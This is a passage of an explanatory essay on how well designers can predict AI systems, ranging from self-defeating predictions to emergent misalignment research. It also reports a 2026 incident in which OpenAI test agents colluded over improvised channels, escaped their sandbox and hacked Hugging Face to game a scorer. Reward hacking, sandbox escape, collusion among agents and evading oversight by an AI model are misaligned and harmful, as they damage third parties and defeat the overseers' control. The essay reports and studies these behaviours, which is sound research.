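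This conclusion holds only if the storage cost grows faster than the sales. If the owner lost only e × x, he would gain from any program with e below 1, however many bottles it made. The conclusion also requires that nothing else limits the program. If the machinery can't make more than 10 thousand bottles a day, the designer can tolerate an error of 0.1 even with a far more capable program.

Another reply is that people could correct the goal after seeing what the system does, or that the system could start out uncertain about its goal and learn it from people. According to the essay, correction only gives the designer several attempts at predicting the right goal, and a system that learns its goal must still learn the right one. But several attempts help a lot if the early mistakes do little harm. The owner of the bottle factory would lose little if someone noticed the unsold bottles in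 the first week, although Wiener feared that nobody would notice in time.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want to predict whether a system's behaviour will lead to outcomes in some acceptable set, such as those in which humanity does not go extinct. They do not ask for predictions of every action, which they say would defeat the purpose of building the system. They suspect that even this property-level prediction may be impossible for a highly intelligent system. They argue that no such system can be certain what it will decide before it has weighed the reasons. They also argue that a method for predicting whether the system is safe would have to be simpler than the system, so the system could run the method on itself and learn its decision before weighing the reasons. Since they think this is impossible, they conclude that no such method exists.

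They admit that they have no proof of the starting assumption, and that their argument does not rule out predictions that are only probable. For example, a person doesn't have to think about dinner in detail to be fairly confident that he won't have ice cream. They also consider building a system that can't run the method on itself, or using a predictor that is more complex than the system but not intelligent, but they doubt that either would work. They want proof that the error stays within a set margin if designers have to rely on probabilities.

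The assumption is plausible for a particular decision but much less so for every property of that decision. Suppose a highly intelligent program controls a hospital pump that can't deliver more than 10 mg in 24 hours. The program can know that the pump will stay within this limit before it considers any patient. Knowing this doesn't cut its deliberation short, because it still has to decide on the dose.

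In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that alignment is hard even by a lenient standard. He says he would accept a powerful AI system that did some important piece of engineering if it had a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks that anyone who could make such a system less than roughly certain to kill everyone could probably get the risk below 5 per cent with only slightly more effort. The equivalent in the bottle factory would be a designer whose error e is 5, so that the owner loses money whether she can tolerate an error of 0.1 or 0.001.

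## Predictions that the predicted agent can defeat

None of the forecasts discussed so far affected the system it was about. Deep Blue's search, for example, did not change when its programmers guessed its next move. But some systems respond to predictions of their own behaviour. The designer of such a system may be unable to announce a correct prediction, even if she knows everything about the system and it is far simpler than MYCIN.

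### A lamp that does the opposite

Suppose the designer builds a lamp with a display beside it. At 11:59 she enters a prediction of what the lamp will do at noon, either LIGHT or DARK. The circuit lights the lamp at noon if and only if the display shows DARK, so either prediction will be wrong.

Let P be the displayed prediction and A the lamp's action, with 1 for light and 0 for dark. The circuit makes A = 1 − P, and a correct prediction needs P = A, so

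P = 1 − P.

The only solution is P = 1/2, which is not one of the two things she can enter.

A system like this is a counterpredictive device. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a similar box with a red and a green light. A deterministic world could contain such a device, since a person could write the program for it. Knowing more doesn't help the predictor. Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, imagines a superintelligence that knows every law of physics and can calculate without limit. It must press a blue or a red button at 11:59 to record which bulb will be on at noon, and a sensor then switches on the other bulb.

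The designer can still predict the lamp perfectly if she keeps her prediction hidden. If she enters DARK on the display and writes "light" in her notebook, her written prediction is correct. If she leaves the display blank, the rule keeps the lamp dark, and she can write "dark" instead. Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, makes the same point about a predictor that has stored the correct answer in its memory. The predictor has predicted correctly, but it can't reveal the answer without making it false.

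She also knows that every prediction she displays will fail, which is a perfect second-order prediction. She can't use this knowledge by working out the answer and then displaying the opposite, because the device acts on the prediction she finally gives, however often she reverses it. Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, call this strategy a frequent first response. Running a copy of the lamp doesn't help either. The copy needs the same display as the original, so she has to choose what to display before she can learn anything from the copy.

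The more options a device has, the less a bystander learns from knowing that it always defies the prediction. Suppose there are ten lamps, and the device always lights one that the display didn't name. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, notes that a bystander who knows only this can rule out just one option. That would remove all of the bystander's uncertainty if there were two lamps, but with ten it reduces it only from log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits to log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17. Scriven adds that an agent can defeat at most one fewer predictor than it has options, because if ten people each name a different lamp, one of them will be right.

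### Popper and MacKay

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a calculating machine cannot predict all its own future states. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, find three arguments in his work. Two of them are about the machine's capacity. It can't fully describe its own activity of describing, and it can't store enough information about itself. For example, a computer with a million bits of memory would generally need all of them to store a prediction of what its memory will contain a minute from now, leaving no room for the program that makes the prediction.

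The other argument uses Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some questions unanswered, including whether the system itself is consistent. Popper suggested that a machine couldn't predict whether it would later be able to answer such a question about the information it would then have. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a designer could build a machine that responds to mathematical questions with an error message, and that this response would be easy to predict.

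The London Review of Books review of Popper's *The Open Universe* calls it reasonable to say that no calculator can predict its own future. This is plausible for its whole future, but a computer can easily predict some of its own actions, such as starting a backup at midnight.

According to Takács, Popper also argued that when a second system finds out about its predictor, the system's behaviour depends on the predictor's, so the predictor has to predict itself as well. The lamp's designer is in this position because what the lamp does depends on what she displays.

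From 1960 the brain scientist Donald MacKay developed a different argument, about whether an agent should believe a prediction of its own behaviour. He argued that even if a computer could predict a person's behaviour from complete knowledge of their brain, the person might be wrong to accept the prediction, because accepting it would change the brain that the prediction described.

A program can also defeat a prediction without being designed to. Suppose a program keeps a file of every statement it accepts, and the file has 500 entries. Someone gives it the statement "At noon this file will have 500 entries," and nothing else will arrive before then. The statement is false if the program accepts it, because the file grows to 501 entries, and true if the program rejects it. A prediction of 501 would be true only if the program accepted it. An observer who knows whether the program will accept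 the statement it is given, and tells the program nothing, can predict the number in either case.

According to Rummens and Cuypers, MacKay concluded that a prediction of someone's action is true only if it would hold whether or not that person learned of it and believed it, and he used this to defend free will. Rummens and Cuypers find the requirement implausible because what people do often depends on what they have learned. The requirement would also mean that the designer's notebook entry about the lamp was not true, although the lamp did exactly what she had written.

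Many predictions remain true even when the predicted agent accepts them. Rummens and Cuypers give the example of a man who hears that he will help his neighbour fix a shed, sees no reason not to, and helps. Takács argues that nobody can predict their own decision, because learning the prediction alters the brain and can make the prediction out of date. But learning a prediction can change someone's brain without changing their decision, as when the man gains a new belief but still plans to help.

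### Scriven's proof and the reply to it

Hiding a prediction works only if the system can't infer it. Scriven gives the example of an insurance agent who turns down a driver with a terrible record. The agent hasn't announced a prediction, but the driver can tell that the agent expects another accident, and may drive more carefully and prove the agent wrong.

Scriven turns this into a proof about a predictor and an agent that wants to avoid prediction, whom Lewis and Richardson call the avoider. The avoider has at least two options and chooses rationally. It also knows all the information that the predictor is using, and has time to work out what follows from it. Finally, it cares more about being unpredicted than about which option it gets. Scriven's condition for this is

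u > max ūᵢ − min ūᵢ,

where ūᵢ is the value of option i when the predictor has predicted it, and u is the extra value of choosing something unpredicted.

Suppose a card-playing program can choose between a move worth 5 points and one worth 3, and gets 4 extra points if its opponent doesn't expect the move it makes. If the opponent expects the better move, the program gets 3 + 4 = 7 points from the other one, so it switches. If surprise adds only 1 point, switching gives it 4 points instead of 5, so it plays the better move even though the opponent expects it. An agent that gains only a little from surprising its opponent can therefore still be predictable.

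The proof itself is short:

1. Suppose the predictor's information implies that the avoider will choose option a.
2. The avoider has the same information, so it can work out that the predictor expects a.
3. It therefore chooses something else.
4. So the information implied something false, or it didn't imply any particular choice.

Scriven thinks this is worse for the predictor than having to keep a prediction secret. He writes, "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." He also says the avoider can be a computer, because the wish to defeat predictions is simple to program.

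Lewis and Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven's proof takes for granted that the predictor and the avoider can both have enough time when they compete. The avoider needs enough time to repeat the predictor's calculation, and the predictor needs enough time to finish it. If the predictor doesn't finish, its failure shows only that this particular predictor was too slow.

A simple case shows how this can be impossible. Suppose each side works by simulating the other, and needs 1,000 steps more than the other side uses. Let x be the number of steps the predictor can take and y the number the avoider can take. For both to finish, it must be true that

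x ≥ y + 1,000 and y ≥ x + 1,000.

Adding these inequalities gives 0 ≥ 2,000, so the predictor and the avoider can't both finish. A predictor with 1,000,000 steps loses to an avoider with 1,001,000, and that avoider loses to a predictor with 1,002,000. For every predictor, there is some avoider that it can't predict, but this doesn't imply the conclusion Scriven wanted, that a single avoider can defeat every predictor.

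He could try to rescue it with an avoider that postpones its choice for as long as it needs. Lewis and Richardson answer that if such an avoider is possible, so is a predictor that also takes as long as it needs. The two would then calculate forever unless both could finish, and Lewis and Richardson don't accept that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

This is a good objection to Scriven's version, but it doesn't affect the lamp. The lamp only reads the result of the designer's calculation, without repeating it, and reading takes one step however long she spent calculating. Ismael points out that the order of cause and effect matters here, not speed. As long as the prediction reaches the device before the device acts, making the predictor faster doesn't help.

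An avoider that can't work out the prediction can still choose at random. With n equally likely options, the predictor's chance of guessing right is 1/n. Scriven calculates that working out the prediction gains the avoider u/n more than choosing at random, where u is the value of surprise, so with ten options the extra gain is only a tenth of u.

### Where the failure comes from

Philosophers now call this problem the paradox of predictability. It looks like a paradox because, in a deterministic world, Laplace's demon should be able to predict what any device will do.

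Rummens and Cuypers explain it by counting equations. Let U₀ be the state of the universe at the start. In a deterministic universe, U₀ settles both the embedded predictor's prediction P, which is a physical event such as a number on a slip of paper, and the action A:

P = g(U₀) and A = h(U₀).

These two equations already fix P and A. A successful prediction adds a third, P = A, which may be inconsistent with them. An observer outside the universe makes a prediction P* that isn't a physical event and affects nothing, so that observer can set P* equal to A. They think Scriven confused these two cases. In step 4, he says that the information implied nothing or something false, but in a deterministic universe complete information does imply what the avoider will do, although the embedded predictor can't deduce it without changing it.

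If the action depends on the prediction, so that A = f(P), a correct prediction has to satisfy

P = f(P).

Whether this has a solution depends on f. A device that always did what the display showed would make every prediction correct. Rummens and Cuypers add that predictors usually avoid the problem because they have a negligible effect on what they are predicting. For example, an astronomer predicting Jupiter's orbit can ignore the tiny gravitational pull that the calculations exert on the planet.

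Ismael's solution has two parts. First, determinism doesn't guarantee that anyone inside the universe could predict everything. A set of past events fixes the future only if nothing else exists that could interfere, and a predictor can't tell from any number of collected facts that there are no more. Also, nothing travels faster than light, so influences can arrive at noon from places that nobody could have observed at 11:59. Second, the prediction interferes with the event it is about. The lamp case depends almost entirely on this second part, because the designer's display would still fail if she could rule out every outside disturbance.

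The philosopher Victor Gijsbers, whose argument Takács summarises, traces the paradox to the halting problem instead. If a device can run the predictor's method, it can calculate the prediction and do the opposite, even if the predictor hides the prediction. The argument has the same form as the halting proof, and it also applies to a predictor outside the universe who uses that method.

Suppose the lamp has no display but contains a copy of the designer's prediction program. It runs the program on a description of its own circuit, then does the opposite of what the program predicts. Like a halting checker run on q, the program in the halting proof, her program will either be wrong about this lamp or fail to answer by noon. But she is not limited to that program, and if she knows that it prints "dark" for this lamp, she can work out that the lamp will light.

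Rummens denies that undecidability lies behind every case, and the original lamp supports him, since it has only two possible displays and both are easy to check. Takács sides with Gijsbers and concludes that there is a formal proof that nobody can ever predict a deterministic system. The designer's notebook refutes that conclusion, taken literally. Takács also holds that the paradox arises because no agent can predict itself. Yet the designer can decide in the morning to enter DARK whatever happens, and correctly predict both that she will and that the lamp will light. The displayed prediction still fails, even though she has predicted herself.

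Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, argues that the paradox is worse than people have realised and that the existing solutions are inadequate. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) argues that the paradox has no implications for the predictability of deterministic systems. This second claim is right about hidden predictions of the original lamp, but it is less convincing for a designer who has to announce her prediction, since no amount of knowledge would let her announce a correct one.

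### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

A forecaster who knows how people will respond to a forecast can sometimes account for their response. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that under certain conditions a public forecast can come true even though it influences the people it is about.

Suppose a hospital's physicians share an expert system that slows down when many of them use it. Every morning the designer publishes a forecast p of the share who will log on at nine o'clock. The higher the forecast, the more of them decide to wait, so the share who actually log on is

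f(p) = 0.7 − 0.4p.

If she forecasts 70 per cent, only 42 per cent log on. If she then forecasts 42 per cent, about 53 per cent do. The forecast comes true when p = f(p), so she solves

p = 0.7 − 0.4p, or 1.4p = 0.7, which gives p = 0.5.

If she publishes 50 per cent, 50 per cent log on. She could also find this number by publishing the previous day's result each morning. The forecasts would be 70, 42, 53.2 and 48.7 per cent, with each error 0.4 times the previous one and in the opposite direction.

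A forecast of this kind always exists if p and f(p) both lie between 0 and 1 and f is continuous, meaning that its graph has no jumps. The gap f(p) − p can't be negative at p = 0, where it equals f(0), and can't be positive at p = 1, where it equals f(1) − 1. Because the gap is also continuous, it must be zero for some p from 0 to 1. The forecast comes true at that p, which mathematicians call a fixed point of f.

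Scriven objects that real people's responses may change abruptly as the forecast changes. Suppose a candidate will get 55 per cent of the vote if the published forecast gives her 50 per cent or less. If the forecast shows her winning, some of her supporters switch to the underdog and she gets 45 per cent. No published forecast of her share or of the winner can then be right. If fewer supporters switched and she still got 52 per cent, a forecast of 52 per cent would come true.

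He also points out that the forecaster has to know things the voters don't, both how they would have voted without a forecast and how they respond to one. He thinks the voters could find out how they would have voted by repeating the poll, and that finding out how they respond to a forecast would be only a little harder. One contrary voter with enough money could then spoil the forecast.

The same condition separates two kinds of contrary lamp. Suppose the display now shows a probability p that the lamp will light. One lamp uses a truly random source and lights with probability f(p) = 1 − p. This function is continuous, and its fixed point is p = 0.5. If the designer displays 50 per cent every day for 1,000 days, the lamp will light on about 500 of them, so her forecast is correct as a probability, although she can't predict on which days the lamp will light.

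The other lamp is deterministic. It lights if the display shows less than 50 per cent and stays dark otherwise. Its f drops from 1 to 0 at 0.5 and never equals the displayed probability, so no probability she displays can be correct. If she displays 50 per cent for 1,000 days, for example, the lamp never lights. She can still predict it correctly in her notebook every day. With the random lamp, she can display a correct probability, but her notebook prediction for any particular day can't beat a coin toss.

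Some responses have more than one fixed point. If f(p) = 3p² − 2p³, then forecasts of 0, 50 and 100 per cent would all be accurate. This could happen if customers withdraw their money from a bank only when they expect others to do the same. A forecaster who publishes one of these numbers is partly choosing the outcome. Ismael gives an extreme case in which someone asks a machine what answer it is about to display, and any answer it displays is correct.

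### When a designer has this problem

MYCIN couldn't react to its designers' predictions, because it had no rule that mentioned their expectations and no access to their notes. The designers could announce its advice for a patient in advance without affecting how it applied its rules. But physicians who heard that the program would recommend gentamicin might order another test or answer a doubtful question differently.

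The problem arises when a system can learn or infer its designer's prediction and then acts on it. A program that can read the designer's files might find the prediction there. A card-playing program can infer from its opponent's bets what she expects. Scriven concludes from such contests that a predictor who secretly has good information about an opponent should save it until a lot is at stake, because using it reveals it.

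A prediction can also change what the designer builds. Suppose she predicts that the dosing program will give 10 mg to a patient with weak kidneys, and rewrites the rule before any such patient arrives. The program then never gives that dose. Her prediction was still accurate about the program before the rewrite, so she should record which version it was about. Scriven gives a similar example of a comet that people intercept and destroy because its return was predicted.

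If she wants to forecast what will happen after people have reacted, she needs a fixed point again. Suppose a configuration program like XCON would get 20 orders in a thousand wrong if nobody expected any errors. When the designer forecasts p errors, the staff check more carefully and prevent p/4 of them. The number that remains is 20 − p/4, so her forecast comes true if

p = 20 − p/4, which gives p = 16.

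She can publish that number safely if she is right about how the staff respond. If she forecasts 20, they prevent five errors, and her forecast looks worse than it was.

A contrary system can't defeat every prediction, because some don't depend on its choice. Scriven thinks that psychologists can learn more from statements about what a person is able to do than from exact laws of behaviour. The designer can make the same kind of statement about the hospital pump. If the pump can't deliver more than 10 mg in 24 hours, she can show the program that limit every morning. Even a program built to falsify her predictions couldn't make this one false by choosing a different dose.

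## What developers of trained systems foresee and what they miss

Most of the programs discussed so far follow rules that somebody wrote by hand, and a patient designer can at least read them. A trained system's behaviour comes from numerical parameters that a training program has adjusted to fit data. The designer can print out these parameters, but she won't find a rule among them. The largest language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have hundreds of billions of parameters. Their designer chooses the data, an architecture (the arrangement of units that the parameters connect) and an objective, which is a formula for scoring the system's output. The training program then changes the parameters in many small steps that tend to improve the score.

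Suppose the designer of the dosing program replaces her rules with a small system trained on hospital records. In the records, patients with only a severe infection got 5 mg, those who also had weak kidneys got 2 mg, and those with a severe infection and a resistant strain got 10 mg. No patient had all three findings. One system might learn to add 5 mg for a severe infection, subtract 3 mg for weak kidneys and add 5 mg for a resistant strain. This fits every record. For a patient with all three findings, the total is 5 − 3 + 5 = 7 mg, and the nearest permitted dose is 5 mg. Another system might learn to give 2 mg to every patient with a severe infection and weak kidneys, whatever the strain. This also fits every record, but the patient with all three findings would get 2 mg.

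The two systems give different answers in all 512 possible cases that combine these findings. Both have a perfect score, so the designer can't tell from the score which one she has. Here she could find out by reading three numbers, but in a system with hundreds of billions of numbers, she would have to think of testing that combination.

In 1950, Turing wanted his definition of a machine to include those whose builders had used largely experimental methods and couldn't satisfactorily describe how the result worked. He expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what was happening inside it, most of all during the later education of a machine with a well-tried design. Designers of language models now do a lot of this later education. They call it fine-tuning, and it means training a working model a little more on a smaller set of examples.

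### Forecasts from size, data and computing power

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a large collection of text. Its loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Designers can forecast the average loss well. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

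L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D. Other researchers have disputed the exact constants, so they are best taken as illustrative.

For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94. Doubling both takes about four times the computing power and lowers the loss to about 1.89. The model's typical (geometric average) probability for the correct token rises from 14.4 to 15.1 per cent. A designer can calculate this before paying for the larger model. OpenAI's "GPT-4 Technical Report" (2023) describes a successful forecast of GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

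But she can't tell from a loss of 1.89 whether the model can do long multiplication. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples of what they called emergent abilities, which larger models had but small ones lacked, and which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the small models. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. If a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.1 to 2.8 to 35 per cent. A researcher who counts only fully correct answers therefore sees almost no success for a long time and then a sudden improvement.

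This suggests that a designer could forecast abilities by choosing a smoother measure, but that doesn't always work. Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reviewed existing data on such forecasts in 2025 and found that performance on particular tasks followed a predictable trend only 39 per cent of the time. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. The designer also has to choose a task before she can forecast performance on it, and she can't determine how a model will behave just by forecasting its abilities.

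### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the reply contains a security flaw without mentioning it. A designer would expect this to produce a model that writes unsafe code. But when the researchers asked questions unrelated to programming, the model sometimes suggested violence as a way to make quick money or called for the end of humanity. It listed leading Nazis when asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

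*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the fine-tuned model's original rate of misaligned answers was 20 per cent on eight questions that the researchers had picked because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent, which is a better guide to how often an unselected question would get a misaligned answer. At that rate, a designer who checks ten answers has a 54 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong, assuming the answers are independent. If she asks only about code, she may never see a misaligned answer.

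In the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans says the misalignment went away when the researchers used secure code in an otherwise nearly identical dataset. It also mostly went away when the user in each example had asked for flawed code, say for a computer security class. So it mattered both that the code was flawed and that the flaws were hidden from a user who had not asked for them.

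He offers a partial explanation. A model could fit the examples by playing an assistant that is malicious about code and kind about everything else, but the text it was first trained on contains few characters like that. An assistant that is bad in general also fits the examples, and is perhaps more likely given everything else the model has learned. Similarly, in the dosing example, two systems fitted the same records but differed on a patient the records didn't cover.

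Evans knows of no theory or argument that had predicted the result. He and his colleagues also asked some people to predict it without telling them the outcome, and these people didn't expect it. He calls this a little survey and gives no figures, so it is weak evidence about how many researchers could have guessed. But the people he asked had an advantage over an ordinary designer, because the question told them which experiment to think about. A designer preparing coding examples would have no obvious reason to worry about what the system says on an unrelated topic such as dinner parties.

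### What follow-up studies can and can't predict

Once researchers knew about the effect, they could look for it elsewhere. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and mathematics. All eight datasets caused broad misalignment, while correct advice in the same subjects did not. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, a model answered a request for quick money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice, so a designer who removed only the obvious mistakes from the training data might leave in the more harmful ones.

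Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. Because a score contains far less information than a written example, they infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has some representation of it. If so, a designer who checks only her examples for bad opinions may miss them, since the opinions can come from the original model.

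Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models, whose parameters anyone can download. They trained each model on insecure code and on secure code, then repeated this with a second seed for the random numbers used in training. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, were significantly more misaligned after insecure code with both seeds. Three others were significantly more misaligned with only one seed. Noise in the test may explain part of that difference, since all three moved in the same direction both times. Still, both runs used the same data, architecture and objective, so a designer may be unable to predict the result of a second run even after seeing the first.

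Size looked like a useful predictor in these experiments, where the number of parameters had a correlation of 0.67 with the strength of the effect. But Schreiber and Goldstein also cite work by James Chua and colleagues on a 32-billion-parameter model, far below the apparent threshold. That model showed no misalignment after training on insecure code but had a misalignment rate of about 42 per cent after medical training. A designer who had concluded from the coding experiments that small models were safe would have badly misjudged the effect of medical training.

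The timing was more encouraging. In one run, the model DeepSeek-V3.1 learned 93 per cent of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before significant misalignment appeared. Across the seven runs with misalignment, the researchers could stop early and keep an average of 93 per cent of the learning. They call the effect an avoidable artefact of training for too long. This is fair for a designer who already knows to test for it, but the last safe step varied from 8 to 36, so she couldn't choose a stopping point in advance.

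The rate of misaligned answers is hard to predict partly because researchers measure it in different ways. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8 per cent for models fine-tuned on medicine, 34.5 per cent for finance and 27.3 per cent for sport. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports 16.67 to 35 per cent across four models, and few misaligned answers after training on good examples. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that such figures depend on the questions, the language model that judges the answers and the score at which an answer counts as misaligned.

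A larger test used 3,202 items to cover eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, across eight models and 13 datasets. Models with almost the same overall rate of bad behaviour could misbehave in very different ways, so a designer who correctly forecast the rate would still not know whether to expect lies or dangerous advice. The matched models trained on harmless answers showed almost no effect, which is good evidence that the content of the training examples matters. Researchers still disagree about why it matters so broadly.

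The effects of repairs can be just as hard to predict. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment with about 200 good examples. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples also seemed to cure a model almost immediately and permanently. The researchers then found that this was largely due to a difference in reply length. When they matched the lengths, the models could become misaligned again, and they switched back and forth as the training data changed. A designer who had read all the examples for their meaning would probably not have thought to compare their lengths.

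### Looking inside the model

A trained system's parameters are partly readable. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activity inside a model into about two million features, only a few of which are active at a time. They compared the features before and after bad fine-tuning, took the 1,000 whose activity had increased most, and turned each one up or down to see how the answers changed. Turning up a feature they named the "toxic persona" made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and turning it down in the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

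In some cases, this feature revealed that a model was misaligned before the researchers saw any misaligned answers in their tests. That early warning is useful, but it comes after at least some of the training has happened. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the activity a test question causes in a model before fine-tuning could help predict how aligned the model's answer would be afterwards. If this holds up, a designer might be able to tell before fine-tuning which questions will get the most misaligned answers. But she would have no reason to check unless she suspected that her training data could do harm.

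Evans describes a case that Anthropic, another AI company, apparently didn't foresee. Anthropic trains some "helpful-only" models for internal use, which answer every request so that researchers can measure dangerous abilities. These models turned out to have somewhat malicious tendencies of their own, beyond their willingness to help with anything. Evans also describes an Anthropic experiment, closer to normal training, in which a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks became more broadly misaligned. In a similar earlier experiment, Wang and colleagues found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. A designer who knew of both results could expect rewarding cheating to cause trouble, but couldn't predict how far it would spread.

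### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were working as agents that could each use a computer and take many steps without a person directing them. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to find the limits of what the models could do.

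OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. Its staff had relied on a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep the agents away from the internet and the company's other systems. The staff thought of a shared internal service as a place for the agents to get software, but the agents also used it to leave one another messages, and some of them reached the internet through it. The agents therefore had many more options than OpenAI had in mind.

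METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days in total. The resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), states that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

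Explanations of the attack changed as people learned more. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's August report still describes them as trying to find solutions online. METR instead concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but they assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer they had obtained improperly.

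As far as METR knows, the scorer made no such check. A designer who knew the scoring code and how the agents would do almost anything for a passing score might have predicted that they would submit the answers and stop. To predict the attack, she would also have needed to know about their mistake. METR's explanation seems more likely than the earlier one because the agents already had the answers. It is still provisional because the investigators went through about 1,300 very long transcripts using AI tools that they describe as often unreliable.

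### What OpenAI learned about its training

After the incident, OpenAI searched the records of millions of training and test runs for similar behaviour and found that some agents had received rewards for getting around obstacles in ways nobody intended. One agent, which had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, found a way to reach the original, copied it and got a reward. In one of the training runs behind the main model in the attack, out-of-bounds probing became more frequent as training went on.

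OpenAI thinks the messages may also have come from its training. It had taught its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes some of them generalised this to improvised channels when the tool was switched off. In the run it examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, so someone watching only that rate would have missed a sharp increase in the more serious kind, such as agents sharing data they weren't meant to share.

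The tasks mattered too. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. They made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join in when it let them work for longer. A designer could use these strong patterns to plan another test, but OpenAI found them by looking back with a particular incident in mind.

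The behaviour also depended heavily on the test conditions. When OpenAI repeated the evaluation with the software and instructions it uses in its products, the models' tendency to break into outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold. The original test measured what the models could do with few restraints, as intended, but it was a poor guide to how often customers would see this behaviour.

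### What people had foreseen

OpenAI had foreseen the general problem. It calls reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in an unintended way, a long-standing problem that it has studied for years. It had also built its sandbox partly to stop unauthorised traffic to the internet, so it presumably thought such traffic was possible. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of similar incidents across the major AI companies. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, after the attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during tests.

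The cooperation was probably harder to foresee. OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of a group of agents carrying out an unauthorised attack. METR found that some agents took part in experiments that might make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. The test scored each agent separately, and a designer who expected each one to pursue only its own score would not have predicted this.

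Yet OpenAI's staff had seen parts of it beforehand. Agents in training began leaving messages for one another in May, and by late that month an internal team had noticed both the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to agents in an ExploitGym test, but the people on call advised that the test could continue. The incident leaders did not yet understand how significant the messages were. OpenAI's knowledge was spread among several people, as knowledge of MYCIN's rules had been.

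In early July, the agents' activity disabled the shared service. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its security tests on 7 July. But the next day, agents found a new way to exchange messages through the service, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of agents' written reasoning to look for signs of deception, cheating and attempts to get around safeguards by any route. It estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

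## Whether a designer can predict where prediction will fail

OpenAI had studied reward hacking for years before the attack on Hugging Face, but the attack still surprised its staff. They knew one way their predictions might fail, but not when or how badly.

Suppose the designer of the dosing program is about to release it to a hundred hospitals. She might make four predictions about her own errors:

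- Some dose will surprise her during the first year.
- About one dose in 1,000 will surprise her.
- Most of the surprises will involve patients with weak kidneys.
- Most of the surprising doses will be too high.

The designer could be right about any one of these and wrong about the rest, just as Digital could predict XCON's error rate but not which orders it would get wrong.

### Whether there will be a surprise

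The safest of the four is usually that some surprise will come. Suppose the designer predicts the dose for each of 1,000 patients and has a 99 per cent chance of being right about each one. If her errors are independent, she will be right about all of them with probability

0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.00004,

or about 1 in 23,000. She should be almost certain that at least one of her predictions is wrong, although she has good reason to stand by each of them. The logician David Makinson described a similar puzzle in 1965, which philosophers call the preface paradox. An author believes every sentence in his book, but writes in the preface that the book is bound to contain mistakes.

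The calculation fails if her errors have a common cause. Suppose her only doubt is whether the engine breaks ties between rules the way she thinks, and she is 99 per cent sure it does. Then there is at least a 99 per cent chance that all 1,000 predictions are right, and she shouldn't expect a surprise.

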